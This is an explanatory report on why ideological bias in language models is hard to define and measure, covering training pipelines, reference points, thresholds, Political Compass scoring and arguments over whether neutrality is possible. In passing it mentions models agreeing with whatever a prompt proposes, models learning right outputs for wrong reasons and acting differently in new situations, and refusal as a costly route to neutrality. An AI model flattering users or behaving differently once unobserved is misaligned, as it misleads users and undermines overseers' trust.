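# Ideological bias in language models: why it is hard to define and measure, and whether it can be proved or disproved

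## How a language model comes to answer a political question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and people ask them about politics. Some of those people dislike the answers and say that the model has an ideological bias, meaning roughly that it favours one political outlook over others. Nobody has settled what would count as favouring. Knowing how a model produces an answer helps explain why the claim of bias is hard to test. This section uses the question "Should the voting age be lowered?" as an example.

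### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers start with a network whose numerical settings are random and feed it a huge collection of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the settings slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model learns what people tend to write after words like "sixteen-year-olds should" from news stories, school essays and forum arguments, without anyone entering an opinion about the voting age.

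This stage produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet fit for practical use. Given the voting-age question, a base model may well write more exam questions instead of answering it, because on web pages such a question is often followed by others.

Companies rarely publish in full how they choose the text a model is trained on, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, and everything that was not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Web pages make up 76% of the final mix of about six trillion tokens, academic documents 14%,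 and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together 0.04%.

Several of these steps affect the political content of the training data, though none is specifically about politics. For example, Austria lets people vote at 16, but the language filter removes most of what Austrians have written about it because it is in German. The team also sorted pages into 24 topics, including politics. They trained many small models on different mixtures of these topics and used the mixture that did best on a set of benchmark tasks to set each topic's share. This increased the shares of science and software. It also set the share of politics, which is an odd way to decide how much political argument to include, though it is hard to name a better one.

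Ettinger and colleagues also filtered pages for quality, using a classifier they trained to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Their examples of good text came from chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language explanations. High-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the training mix, and they dropped many low-scoring pages. A filter like this could favour one side of the voting-age debate without anyone intending it, if the two sides tend to write in different registers.

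Before calling Olmo 3 a base model, the team trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material. This included synthetic questions and answers made from Reddit and Wikipedia pages, and a small portion of example answers of the kind nominally reserved for the next stage, post-training. This complicates later comparisons between the base model and the finished one, because the base model has already been trained on some post-training material.

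### Post-training

Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate example answers to prompts. Whoever writes the examples decides whether a good reply to the voting-age question lists arguments, gives a verdict or declines to answer.

The example answers used to train a model are often written by another model. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the team gathered about 2.15 million prompts, some 300,000 of them from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots. They replaced answers by older OpenAI models with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a WildChat user asked whether 16-year-olds should vote, Olmo 3 may have learned its answer from GPT-4.1, along with whatever OpenAI had decided about how to answer such questions. The team also made one openly political choice.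 When preparing examples for the reasoning version, they removed those whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or too much of what they call "Chinese political values", so someone had to decide what counted as such values.

After imitation comes training on preferences. Suppose the model produces two answers to the voting-age question, one that sets out the arguments and stops, and one that sets them out and then endorses votes at 16. A judge picks the better answer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. In the standard recipe, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays it out, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model to earn high predicted scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. In symbols, training pushes up the average of

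r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and the old model give to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). Two things follow. An answer that was very improbable before this stage stays improbable unless the reward is large. And a slight but steady taste among the judges can grow into a strong habit: if two answers start out equally likely and differ in score by only 0.1, then with β at 0.05 the favoured one ends up about seven times as likely as the other. Real training never reaches the ideal solution, but the direction is right.

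So it matters who judges the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, lists three groups whose preferences influenced the model: the hired labelers who wrote and ranked answers, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and the customers whose prompts the researchers used. The paper acknowledges that those customers do not represent everyone the model affects.

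The Olmo 3 team ranked answers automatically. For many prompts, they took one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a very small one, both made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and marked the large model's answer as better whatever it contained. For others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. This works well for teaching mathematics. On a political prompt, any regular difference between the large and the small model, including a difference in how they treat votes at 16, enters the training data as a preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that AI judges in general may pass on their own biases.

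Some companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the result. The Model Spec makes objectivity a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. In an update on election safeguards, Anthropic says that it uses what it calls character training, which rewards Claude for responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits, and that it trains Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth. However, OpenAI concedes that training can teach behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in new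 situations.

### The prompt and the luck of the draw

Before the user's question about the voting age, the model usually receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or from a company that has built a product on the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) runs to thousands of words and covers everything from song lyrics to bullet points. Some instructions affect political answers only indirectly. An instruction to keep responses brief, for instance, forces a choice about which arguments on the voting age to leave out. Others address politics directly. In the system prompt for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told it to treat a dispute over export controls like any other current political topic, giving a fair account and no personal opinions.

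These instructions do not apply everywhere the model is used. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that updates to its system prompts apply to its website and phone apps but not to the API, which programmers use to reach the model directly. A researcher who sends 5,000 questions through the API may therefore be testing something different from what a voter uses in the app, even though both have the same name. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but outside companies that build on its models write their own system messages.

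The user's wording can also affect the answer. "Should the voting age be lowered?" calls for a survey of arguments, while "Why are politicians so afraid of young voters?" assumes one side's view and "Should children pick the president?" assumes the other's. The answer can also depend on the language of the question, earlier turns of the conversation, saved preferences, and web search results.

In the last step, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A tester can therefore get mixed or unanimous answers from the same model by changing only the temperature. Suppose a model must answer in one word and gives "yes"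 a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At temperature 1, it answers yes in about 60 runs out of 100. At 0.6, which Ettinger and colleagues used to evaluate Olmo 3, it answers yes in about 66. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the model answers yes every time.

### What it takes to measure something like bias

Suppose a running club wants to know how fit its members are. Fitness is the construct, which is what the club wants to measure but can't observe directly. The club therefore needs an operational definition, which states what to measure, how to measure it, and what result counts. It decides that a volunteer will time each member over two kilometres on the flat, and that anyone who finishes in under ten minutes is fit. If a member runs 9:40 on Tuesday and 9:45 on Thursday, and two volunteers' stopwatches agree, the test has good reliability. Validity is whether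 the time measures fitness at all. A strong swimmer with a bad knee will fail every week, so the test can give consistent results without measuring that member's fitness.

According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity. Repeating a question reduces only the random error. For the model that answers yes 60% of the time, thirty runs give an estimate that could easily fall anywhere between 43% and 77%, while two thousand runs narrow it to within about two points. But some models tend to agree with whatever a prompt proposes, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists among the threats to validity. Such a model will agree that the voting age should be lowered and, when asked the reverse, that it should stay at 18. Two thousand runs of the first question would show precisely how often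 the model agrees with that wording, but not whether it favours a lower voting age.

A model's sensitivity to wording can be either a flaw in the test or part of what the test is meant to measure. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats sensitivity to the prompt as a reliability problem, which seems right for small changes of phrasing. But if a model changes its position when the user sounds conservative, that change may be what the tester wanted to find out about.

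Suppose someone at the club proposes a second fitness test, in which members step on and off a bench for five minutes and then take their pulse. If both tests rank the members in about the same order, each supports the other. The requirement that two tests of the same thing should agree is called convergent validity. If they disagree, one test may be bad, or "fitness" may be a name for two things. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about tests of AI systems. When two tests start from different definitions, a mismatch does not show whether the definitions or the instruments caused it. They complain that AI researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a benchmark, and they advise writing the definition down before building the test, so that people who are not engineers can argue about it. Ideology is one of their examples of a contested concept, and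 such concepts have no agreed list of correct scores for checking a new test.

### Coding an answer as left or right

Most tests of political bias involve coding, in which a person or a model reads an answer and follows written rules to mark it as left, right or neutral. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), two annotators read 200 documents and marked whether each supported, rejected or took no side on policies such as expanded social welfare or a "liberal society". A table then converted these positions to left or right, so that support for a liberal society counted as left and opposition to it as right.

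Both steps involve judgement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. The conversion table depends on political judgements, and careful readers could draw it up differently. Ceron and colleagues call the left-right axis a simplification, along with their neutral label, which groups centrist texts with non-political ones. They also note that a slight change can turn a plain description of a tax system into an argument.

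Whether an answer counts as left-wing or right-wing can depend on the table used to code it, as with questions about the voting age. When the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, both parties backed the amendment, so a coder at the time would have had little reason to call support for it left-wing. Proposals in Congress to lower it to 16 have come mostly from Democrats, so a coder who goes by party would now mark a "yes" as left. A coder who goes by principle, and asks whether the answer favours more welfare or freer markets, would mark it as neither left nor right, though both coders would have read the answer correctly.

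These decisions now matter outside research. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the company's own definition to score its models, and Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", so sales to those agencies now depend on how someone defines bias.

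## What the term "ideological bias" leaves unspecified

"The model is biased" is incomplete in the same way as "the station is far". Nobody can check the second sentence without knowing where the walk starts, and nobody can check the first without knowing what an unbiased model would have done. A tester has to fix that reference point and four other things before the claim can come out true or false. A model M is biased if

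d( O(M, P), r ) > t.

Here P is a population of prompts, O(M, P) is whatever the tester records about the model's outputs on those prompts, r is the reference point, d measures the outputs' distance from r, and t is the threshold beyond which that distance counts as bias. Governments can leave these unspecified too. In his late 2025 essay *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall pointed out that the Trump administration had demanded AI free from ideological bias but had not yet explained how to define or measure it.

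### Filling in the formula

A tester can record which side the model picks when forced to choose, which arguments it includes, how often it refuses, or how warmly it writes. These measures can give different results. For example, a model might decline to say whether 16-year-olds should vote, yet write a much better essay in favour than against.

The choice of prompts matters as much. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 prompts on 20 controversial issues in the United States. The prompts came from posts on the discussion site Reddit and ranged from neutral questions to ones strongly charged for or against a policy. People approved of the answers to charged prompts significantly less. So testers who send only polite questions will probably get more flattering results than those who copy what people type when they are angry.

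Different ways of measuring distance from the center can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose each left-wing answer scores −1 and each right-wing answer scores +1, and a model gives left-wing answers on five issues and right-wing answers on five others. Its average score is 0, which looks perfectly centrist. But its average distance from 0, ignoring direction, is 1, the highest possible, because it took a side on every issue.

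Someone also has to choose the threshold for calling a model biased. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. They counted scores within 1.5 of zero as centrist. On the economic axis, Mistral's model scored −1.5 and counted as centrist, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored −1.9 and counted as left-wing. With a cut-off of 1, Mistral's model and DeepSeek-R1 (−1.4) would also count as left-wing, and Cohere's Command (+1.4) would count as right-wing. With a cut-off of 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro would count as centrist. These models are now old, but classifying newer ones this way still requires choosing a cut-off.

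### Candidates for the reference point

Of the five choices, the reference point causes the most trouble, because each candidate has a respectable case behind it.

The midpoint of a scale is the easiest baseline to use, since the test supplies it. But its location depends on which propositions the test's writers chose. If they replace a mild proposition about welfare with a radical one, fewer people will agree, and the same person or model may get a different score. Stray and colleagues note that nobody argues that either the zero point of such a test or the distribution of public opinion is neutral.

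Public opinion at least exists outside the test. A tester who uses it must specify the country, the year, and whether the public includes all adults or only voters. Oddly, a model that matched the majority on every issue would take a side on every issue, and would have to switch sides whenever majority opinion changed.

A tester who uses expert consensus as the standard can either compare the model's answer with what specialists believe or ask experts to judge how the model handled the question. The first approach makes more sense for the effects of a minimum wage than for whether 16-year-olds deserve a vote. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interviewed people from journalism, law, intelligence analysis and other fields, and turned their reasoning into a flowchart that first sorts prompts by type. If the user asks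 for the case for one side, a one-sided answer passes and a refusal fails. If the question contains a false premise, the model must correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asks a "should" question, the model must set out the positions without steering. The flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality". Goldfarb and colleagues concede that they don't know whether an equally qualified panel would have set materially different standards.

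A test of equal treatment compares a model's outputs with each other. For example, a tester asks for one essay in favour of voting at 16 and another against it, then checks whether they are equally good. The tester doesn't need to locate the political centre, but must decide which pairs of requests are true opposites.

The last of the usual candidates is to take no position at all. This is simple to state, and many people would want it for a question like "Who should I vote for?" But a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score, even though the flowchart requires it to carry out some of them.

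Stray and colleagues add a newer candidate, which they call maximum equal approval. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that people on each side of an issue give to an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method first discards every answer for which another answer would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. From the remaining answers, it selects the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, the method could select a refusal that both sides dislike equally, because its gap would be zero.

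### Six issues out of ten

These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same answers. For example, a tester might give a model forced-choice questions on ten issues, each with two sides to pick from. The model picks the left-coded side on six, while most people in the country concerned hold the left-coded view on seven.

| Reference point | What it requires | What the model did | Verdict |
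|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | 5 left-coded answers | 6 | Leans left by 1 |
| Public majority | 7 left-coded answers | 6 | Leans right by 1 |
| No position | 0 answers that take a side | 10 | Fails on all 10 |

Each of the three verdicts is factually accurate. The tally doesn't measure equal treatment, because nobody asked the model to help either side. It also can't show whether the model's answers match expert consensus, unless specialists agree on some of the ten issues.

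Even the comparison with the public depends on how the tester measures distance. The model took the left-coded side on six issues and the public did on seven, so the totals differ by only one. The model could still disagree with the majority on seven of the ten issues, if it took the left-coded side on all three issues where the public goes right and on only three of the seven where the public goes left.

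The lean to the left of the midpoint is also weak evidence of a general lean. If the ten issues are a sample from a much longer list, a model that picked sides by flipping a coin would give six or more left-coded answers about 38% of the time. A tester who wants to claim a general lean needs to add more issues rather than repeat the same ten.

### How the reference point moves

Suppose a model produces the same answer in every country, that the government should make sure everyone has health insurance. Someone who classifies answers by party would label this one left-wing in the United States, where Democrats mostly support the idea and Republicans mostly resist it. In Britain, both Conservative and Labour governments have run a tax-funded health service since 1948, and in Canada, Conservative governments have kept public insurance, so in those countries the answer is close to what every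 governing party has accepted. In Germany, Bismarck's conservative government introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1883, hoping to draw them away from the socialists.

Tariffs show the same thing within one country. The answer "broad tariffs do more harm than good" would have sounded Democratic in 1930, when two Republicans sponsored the Smoot–Hawley tariff and most Democrats in Congress opposed it. It would have sounded closer to Republican in 1993, when more Republicans than Democrats in the House voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2025 it sounded Democratic again, because a Republican president imposed sweeping tariffs over the objections of most Democrats. A model's view on tariffs could therefore stay the same while its partisan label changed.

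Testers can deal with this by specifying a place and date for the reference point. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares the votes a model predicts with votes recorded in real parliaments, then places models and parties on the same map, which is drawn from a survey of experts on European parties. A recorded vote has a date and a country, which is an advantage over a quiz. But voting records have distortions too, because members of parliament vote under party discipline and only on proposals that reach the floor. Stray and colleagues sort people by whether they are for or against each issue instead of by party. Their method would still work if a party changed its position on tariffs, but their participants all live in the United States.

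Calling a model "left-wing" in every country can hide several different findings. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi summarise earlier studies in which ChatGPT sided with the Democrats in the United States, Labour in Britain, Lula in Brazil and the Greens in Germany and the Netherlands. All are on the left in their own countries, but they disagree on some questions, and a model can't match all of them on those.

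### A lean and a fault

The verdicts so far describe only how far a model is from some point, and in which direction. Most people who call a model biased also mean that something is wrong with it and that somebody should fix it.

In their study of political content in training data, Ceron and colleagues chose the word "stance" over "bias" because readers often take a bias to be something that needs correcting. They define a stance as consistently supporting or opposing a policy. This report uses "lean" for the descriptive part of "bias".

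Philosophers have argued over whether the word "bias" can be used neutrally. Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and distinguishes a pejorative sense from an innocuous one. A referee who favours the home team is biased in the pejorative sense, since people blame him for departing from a norm of impartiality. A loaded coin is biased only in the innocuous sense, because it departs systematically from the standard that fair coins set but nobody blames it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the innocuous sense does not serve Kelly's purpose and that philosophers should be suspicious of it. If Berker is right, that is a further reason to use a different word when reporting only a measurement.

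Calling a model's political lean a fault requires a premise about where the model ought to stand. For example, "the model is to the left of the public" is a criticism only if a model ought to share the public's position. Polls and prompts can support the claim that the model is to the left of the public, but no amount of prompting can support the claim that it ought to match the public, because that is a claim about what a model is for.

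*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean is inevitable in aligned models, meaning models that developers have trained to behave according to chosen values. Even if that is true, a critic could still call the lean a fault, but would have to explain which of those values developers should give up to remove it. The paper's evidence that the lean exists is also less secure than it sounds. The paper says that many of the studies have poor methods, especially those that give models multiple-choice questionnaires, yet it treats the number of agreeing studies as convincing, even though studies that share a flaw can agree because of it.

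### Is "bias" an essentially contested concept?

Defining terms settles some arguments about words, but the philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that others would never end. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) imagines a bowling championship with no points and no judges, in which the champions are whoever plays the game best. One team prizes speed, another direction, another swerve. Each team's supporters call their own side the true champions, and can give good reasons. Gallie thought that argument can't resolve disputes about art, democracy and social justice either, though "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" keep them going.

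Gallie set five conditions for calling a concept "essentially contested". People must use the concept to credit some valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts. People must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as the achievement must be able to change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Finally, each side must recognise that others use the term differently, and must use it partly to oppose those other uses.

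The conditions describe an achievement and "bias" names a failing, so they have to be applied to its opposite, neutrality. The first four then fit well. A neutral model might describe both sides fairly, help both equally, keep its opinions to itself and get the facts right, and reasonable people rank these differently. What counts as neutral also changes with circumstances. Nobody in 1956 could have said how a neutral machine should respond to a request for a satirical poem about a senator. The fifth condition, acknowledging that others use different standards, fits researchers better than the public. Goldfarb and colleagues write that their definitions of neutrality may be neither the only ones nor the best, but people who post screenshots of chatbot answers as examples of bias rarely mention other standards.

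Gallie then added two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a merely confused one, in which a single word covers two separate ideas. All users of the concept must acknowledge some original example of the achievement, and it must be plausible that competition between their versions improves it. "Bias" may not meet these conditions. A possible original example is American broadcasting under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. But as *AI's Political Architecture* recounts, critics said that the rule led stations to avoid contentious subjects altogether, so its authority as an example is disputed. Gallie applied this condition leniently, accepting a vague tradition of revolts and reforms as the original example for democracy. On equally lenient terms, the impartial judge and the non-partisan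 civil servant might serve as original examples for neutrality. It is too early to say whether competition improves anything, although the definitions have certainly become more exact.

The term is probably partly confused and partly contested. In the invented example, one person says that the model leans left of the midpoint, and the other says that it leans right of the public. They can stop arguing once each names a reference point. The remaining dispute is over which standard a model used by millions of people should meet, and that looks like an argument of Gallie's kind.

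### Whether a model can be neutral

If neutrality is the standard, it would help to know whether anything can meet it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nothing can. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give several reasons why it is out of reach:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every political outlook shares.
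- The space between left and right contains moderate views, and these are political positions too.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can verify success, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

They also give technical reasons. People with opinions write and select the training data. A model also draws its words at random, so it could be neutral on average and still lean to one side in a particular reply.

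Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, they still propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Four apply to a single output, three to a whole system, and one to all the models in use. In the table, M(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, y* is the answer the user wanted, and k is a minimum chosen in advance.

| Level | Approximation | Formal condition | Main cost |
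|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | M(x) is empty | Frustrates users and can withhold what they need, such as their rights |
| Output | Avoidance: a related reply that doesn't answer | distance from M(x) to y* > k | Even a plain fact about current spending can look like an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) contains every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
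| Output | Output transparency | M(x) comes with a label describing its bias | The biased content is still there |
| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x) is about the same for users K and L | Rules out personal advice |
| System | Reflective neutrality | A user with bias j gets a model with bias j | Can entrench what people already think |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | Users may be swayed even when they know |
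| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Variance of answers across models > k | Contradictory answers and too much to read |

Some of the forms of neutrality in the table are incompatible. For example, a model can't give all users the same answer and also mirror each user's politics. Under the last form, every model on the market could be heavily partisan, as long as they were partisan in different directions.

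Fisher and colleagues also applied their output-level categories to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first decided which kind of response each type of American political question deserved, a choice they call subjective. For contested opinions they wanted several viewpoints, which GPT-4o gave 99.3% of the time. For statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights they wanted a direct answer, so Claude was marked down for giving several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. Scoring the same behaviour differently is defensible, because giving both sides on slavery is not admirable, but it requires someone to decide beforehand that slavery and the voting age belong in different categories. The labels are also rough. GPT-4o assigned them, and human checks on small samples agreed 75% of the time.

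Fisher and colleagues themselves raise one of several objections to the impossibility argument. They suggest that a narrower neutrality may be possible, in which a principle can be justified without assuming that one view of the good life is superior. People would have to accept that this neutrality also depends on values like tolerance. Similarly, a football referee can be neutral between the two teams even though the rules reflect a view of what makes a good game.

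Their second and third reasons also count against only some reference points. The second, that the centre is itself a position, counts against using the midpoint but not against helping both sides equally well. The third, that inaction favours the strong, counts against neutral effects but not neutral treatment. Hall similarly says that neutrality favours the status quo, but this is more a reason to doubt that neutrality is always good than to think it can't exist. The technical reasons show only that a model will never score exactly zero. The same is true of most measured quantities, which is why tests have thresholds.

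"Approximation" may also be the wrong word, because one has to know what something is to approximate it. Maps are a better comparison. No flat map of the Earth can keep all areas, shapes and distances correct, but a mapmaker can keep areas exactly right by distorting shapes. Similarly, a model could come very close to one kind of neutrality in the table while completely failing another. That version of the impossibility claim seems right, and it means that anyone who calls a model "neutral" needs to say which kind of neutrality they mean.

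Stray and colleagues offer a more practical reply. They argue that the purpose of neutrality is to let people who disagree trust the same source, which makes it possible to test whether neutrality can be achieved. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on issues such as abortion and gun control without knowing which model had written them. Each of the 20 issues had at least one answer that won high approval from both sides. The format that most often did best gave each side one short paragraph. Its approval differed between the sides by an average of under 5 percentage points, and was less than 10 points below what people gave an answer that took their own side. So at least one kind of neutrality seems achievable in the United States. However, approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate, and the study deliberately left out purely factual disputes, where an answer both sides approve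 of could be wrong.

### Vague terms that people measure anyway

One objection is that people measure "poverty", "democracy" and "fitness" every day although these terms are vague too, so "ideological bias" may not need a more precise definition. Some evidence supports this. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several language models to rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles, and gave them an eight-part definition that included proportionate coverage, impartial tone and keeping facts apart from opinions. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings on 100 pairs of articles, the models gave exactly the same rating 86% of the time, and only about 4% of ratings flipped between positive and negative. Apparently the models had already learned a working concept of neutrality.

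Human experts can also agree, at least when they have rules to follow. Two experts independently applied the flowchart of Goldfarb and colleagues, and their agreement on whether answers were neutral was 0.72 out of 1. They classified the direction of the lean in non-neutral answers only in American terms, and their agreement on this was 0.65, just below the minimum of 0.67 that the team had set.

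These results show that "bias" can be measured even though its boundaries are vague. Few people would need a formal definition to recognize bias in a model that praises one party and insults the other. But agreement among judges shows only that a measurement is reliable, not that it is valid. Models trained on similar text may apply the same standard of neutrality, one that many readers would reject. The eight-part definition also includes a choice of reference point, because covering views in proportion to their significance is different from covering them equally.

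The term "ideological bias" is vague, but the larger problem is that people disagree about the baseline to measure it from. "Tall" is also vague, since nobody can say at exactly which centimetre it begins, but everyone measures height from the floor. If one person measures bias from the midpoint of a political scale and another measures it from public opinion, agreeing on how large a deviation counts as bias won't settle their argument.

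Once the reference point is settled, the threshold can depend on what the measurement is for. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether democracy is a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree, and Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose of the research. A person choosing between chatbots can compare degrees of bias, but a government agency that may buy only unbiased models needs a yes-or-no answer. If the agency adopted the 1.5-point cut-off for economic scores, it would buy Mistral's model and reject Gemini 1.5 Pro over a difference of 0.4 on a 20-point scale, and Google could reasonably ask it to justify the cut-off.

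## Bias as a position on a political scale

Most researchers studying the politics of language models have given them questionnaires written for people and treated bias as the distance between a model's position on a political scale and the scale's centre. In the formula d(O(M, P), r) > t, the prompts P are the questionnaire's items, O is a coordinate calculated from the model's answers, and r is the zero of the scale. This method is attractive because anyone can repeat the test and it gives a single number. But the number depends on the test as well as the model, and since 2024 researchers have been trying to find out how much the test affects it.

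### How answers become coordinates

The Political Compass Test offers four answers to each of its 62 propositions, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A negative score is left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. The test's website doesn't publish the scoring formula, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked it out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to most of the resulting scores. On the 50 sets they had held back, the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.003 of a point.

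In their reconstruction, 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Switching an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, against 0.47 for a social answer, which is how 18 items can span the same twenty points as 43. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a version of the formula from earlier research, in which every possible answer has its own weight:

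economic score = (sum of weights on economic items) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of weights on social items) / 19.5 + 2.41

The weights and the two constants determine where zero falls, and none of this arithmetic depends on what any population believes. As far as Debevc and colleagues know, nobody has substantially revised the propositions or the weights since the test went online in 2001.

Voting advice questionnaires take their scale from politicians instead. Before Swiss elections, candidates and voters answer the same questions on a site called Smartvote, which tells voters which candidates agree with them. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used it to place language models among the members of the Swiss National Council elected in 2023. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and a model's agreement with a party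 is

agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²).

If a model answers "rather yes" where a politician answers "yes", their agreement on that question is 93.75%. If one answers "yes" and the other "no", it is 0%.

Barmettler drew a map by applying principal component analysis to the answers of 184 members. This method finds the direction along which the members differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most. The two directions accounted for 66.8% of the variation, and the first put the parties in almost exactly their usual left-right order. The centre of the map is the average member, which is easier to defend than a zero nobody can explain, but it moves after every election and means little outside Switzerland.

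### What a score near zero can hide

A model that understood none of the Political Compass propositions could still get a score by picking answers at random. Its economic score would average zero but, by Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's 1.5-point cut-off would therefore label the model left-wing or right-wing in about 45% of runs.

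Other ways of ignoring the content produce more extreme scores. A model that always picks the first option listed lands more than four points from the centre of the social axis, because agreeing moves the score one way on 31 of the social items and the other way on only 12. This matters in practice because language models tend to answer affirmatively, according to evidence cited in *Framing the Narrative* (2026).

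Debevc and colleagues corrected for models' tendency to choose an answer by its position in the list by presenting the options in four arrangements and averaging the results. A model that always picks the first option then scores zero, which makes it look like a centrist. To tell the two apart, they also counted how many individual answers pointed left. For Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, exactly half did, as expected by chance, so its near-central score shows only that it wasn't responding to the propositions. For the largest Gemma 3 model, 71% of economic answers pointed left, which is a real lean, although about three in ten pointed right.

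### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about these tests in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, where they found that models' answers depended on how the questions were asked. According to Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, answers flipped when Röttger's team forced models to choose from the test's four options, and changed again when the team reworded the prompt slightly or let the models answer freely.

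Forced-choice questions are convenient because nobody has to interpret the reply. But people who ask a chatbot whether 16-year-olds should vote rarely require it to pick one of four fixed answers. Without that requirement, a model might set out the arguments and not choose a side. A forced-choice test rules out that reply, so the model's score reflects which option is most probable when it can't answer as it normally would.

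Debevc and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. In the main test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option. In the chat version, the model first answered in its own words and then picked the option that best matched its answer. Ordinary chat moved scores 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end, both small enough to be chance. When Alibaba's Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, the differences from the main test grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two designs, but they suggest that forced choice doesn't create the leftward lean in these models and may even understate it.

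### A measure built on survey research

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, objected to the Political Compass propositions. One proposition is about whether astrology explains many things. Others are loaded, and the test's writers documented little about how they developed the propositions or tried them out on people. Faulborn's team therefore added 27 political items from the World Values Survey, which academics have used for decades, and put all 89 statements to 11 models.

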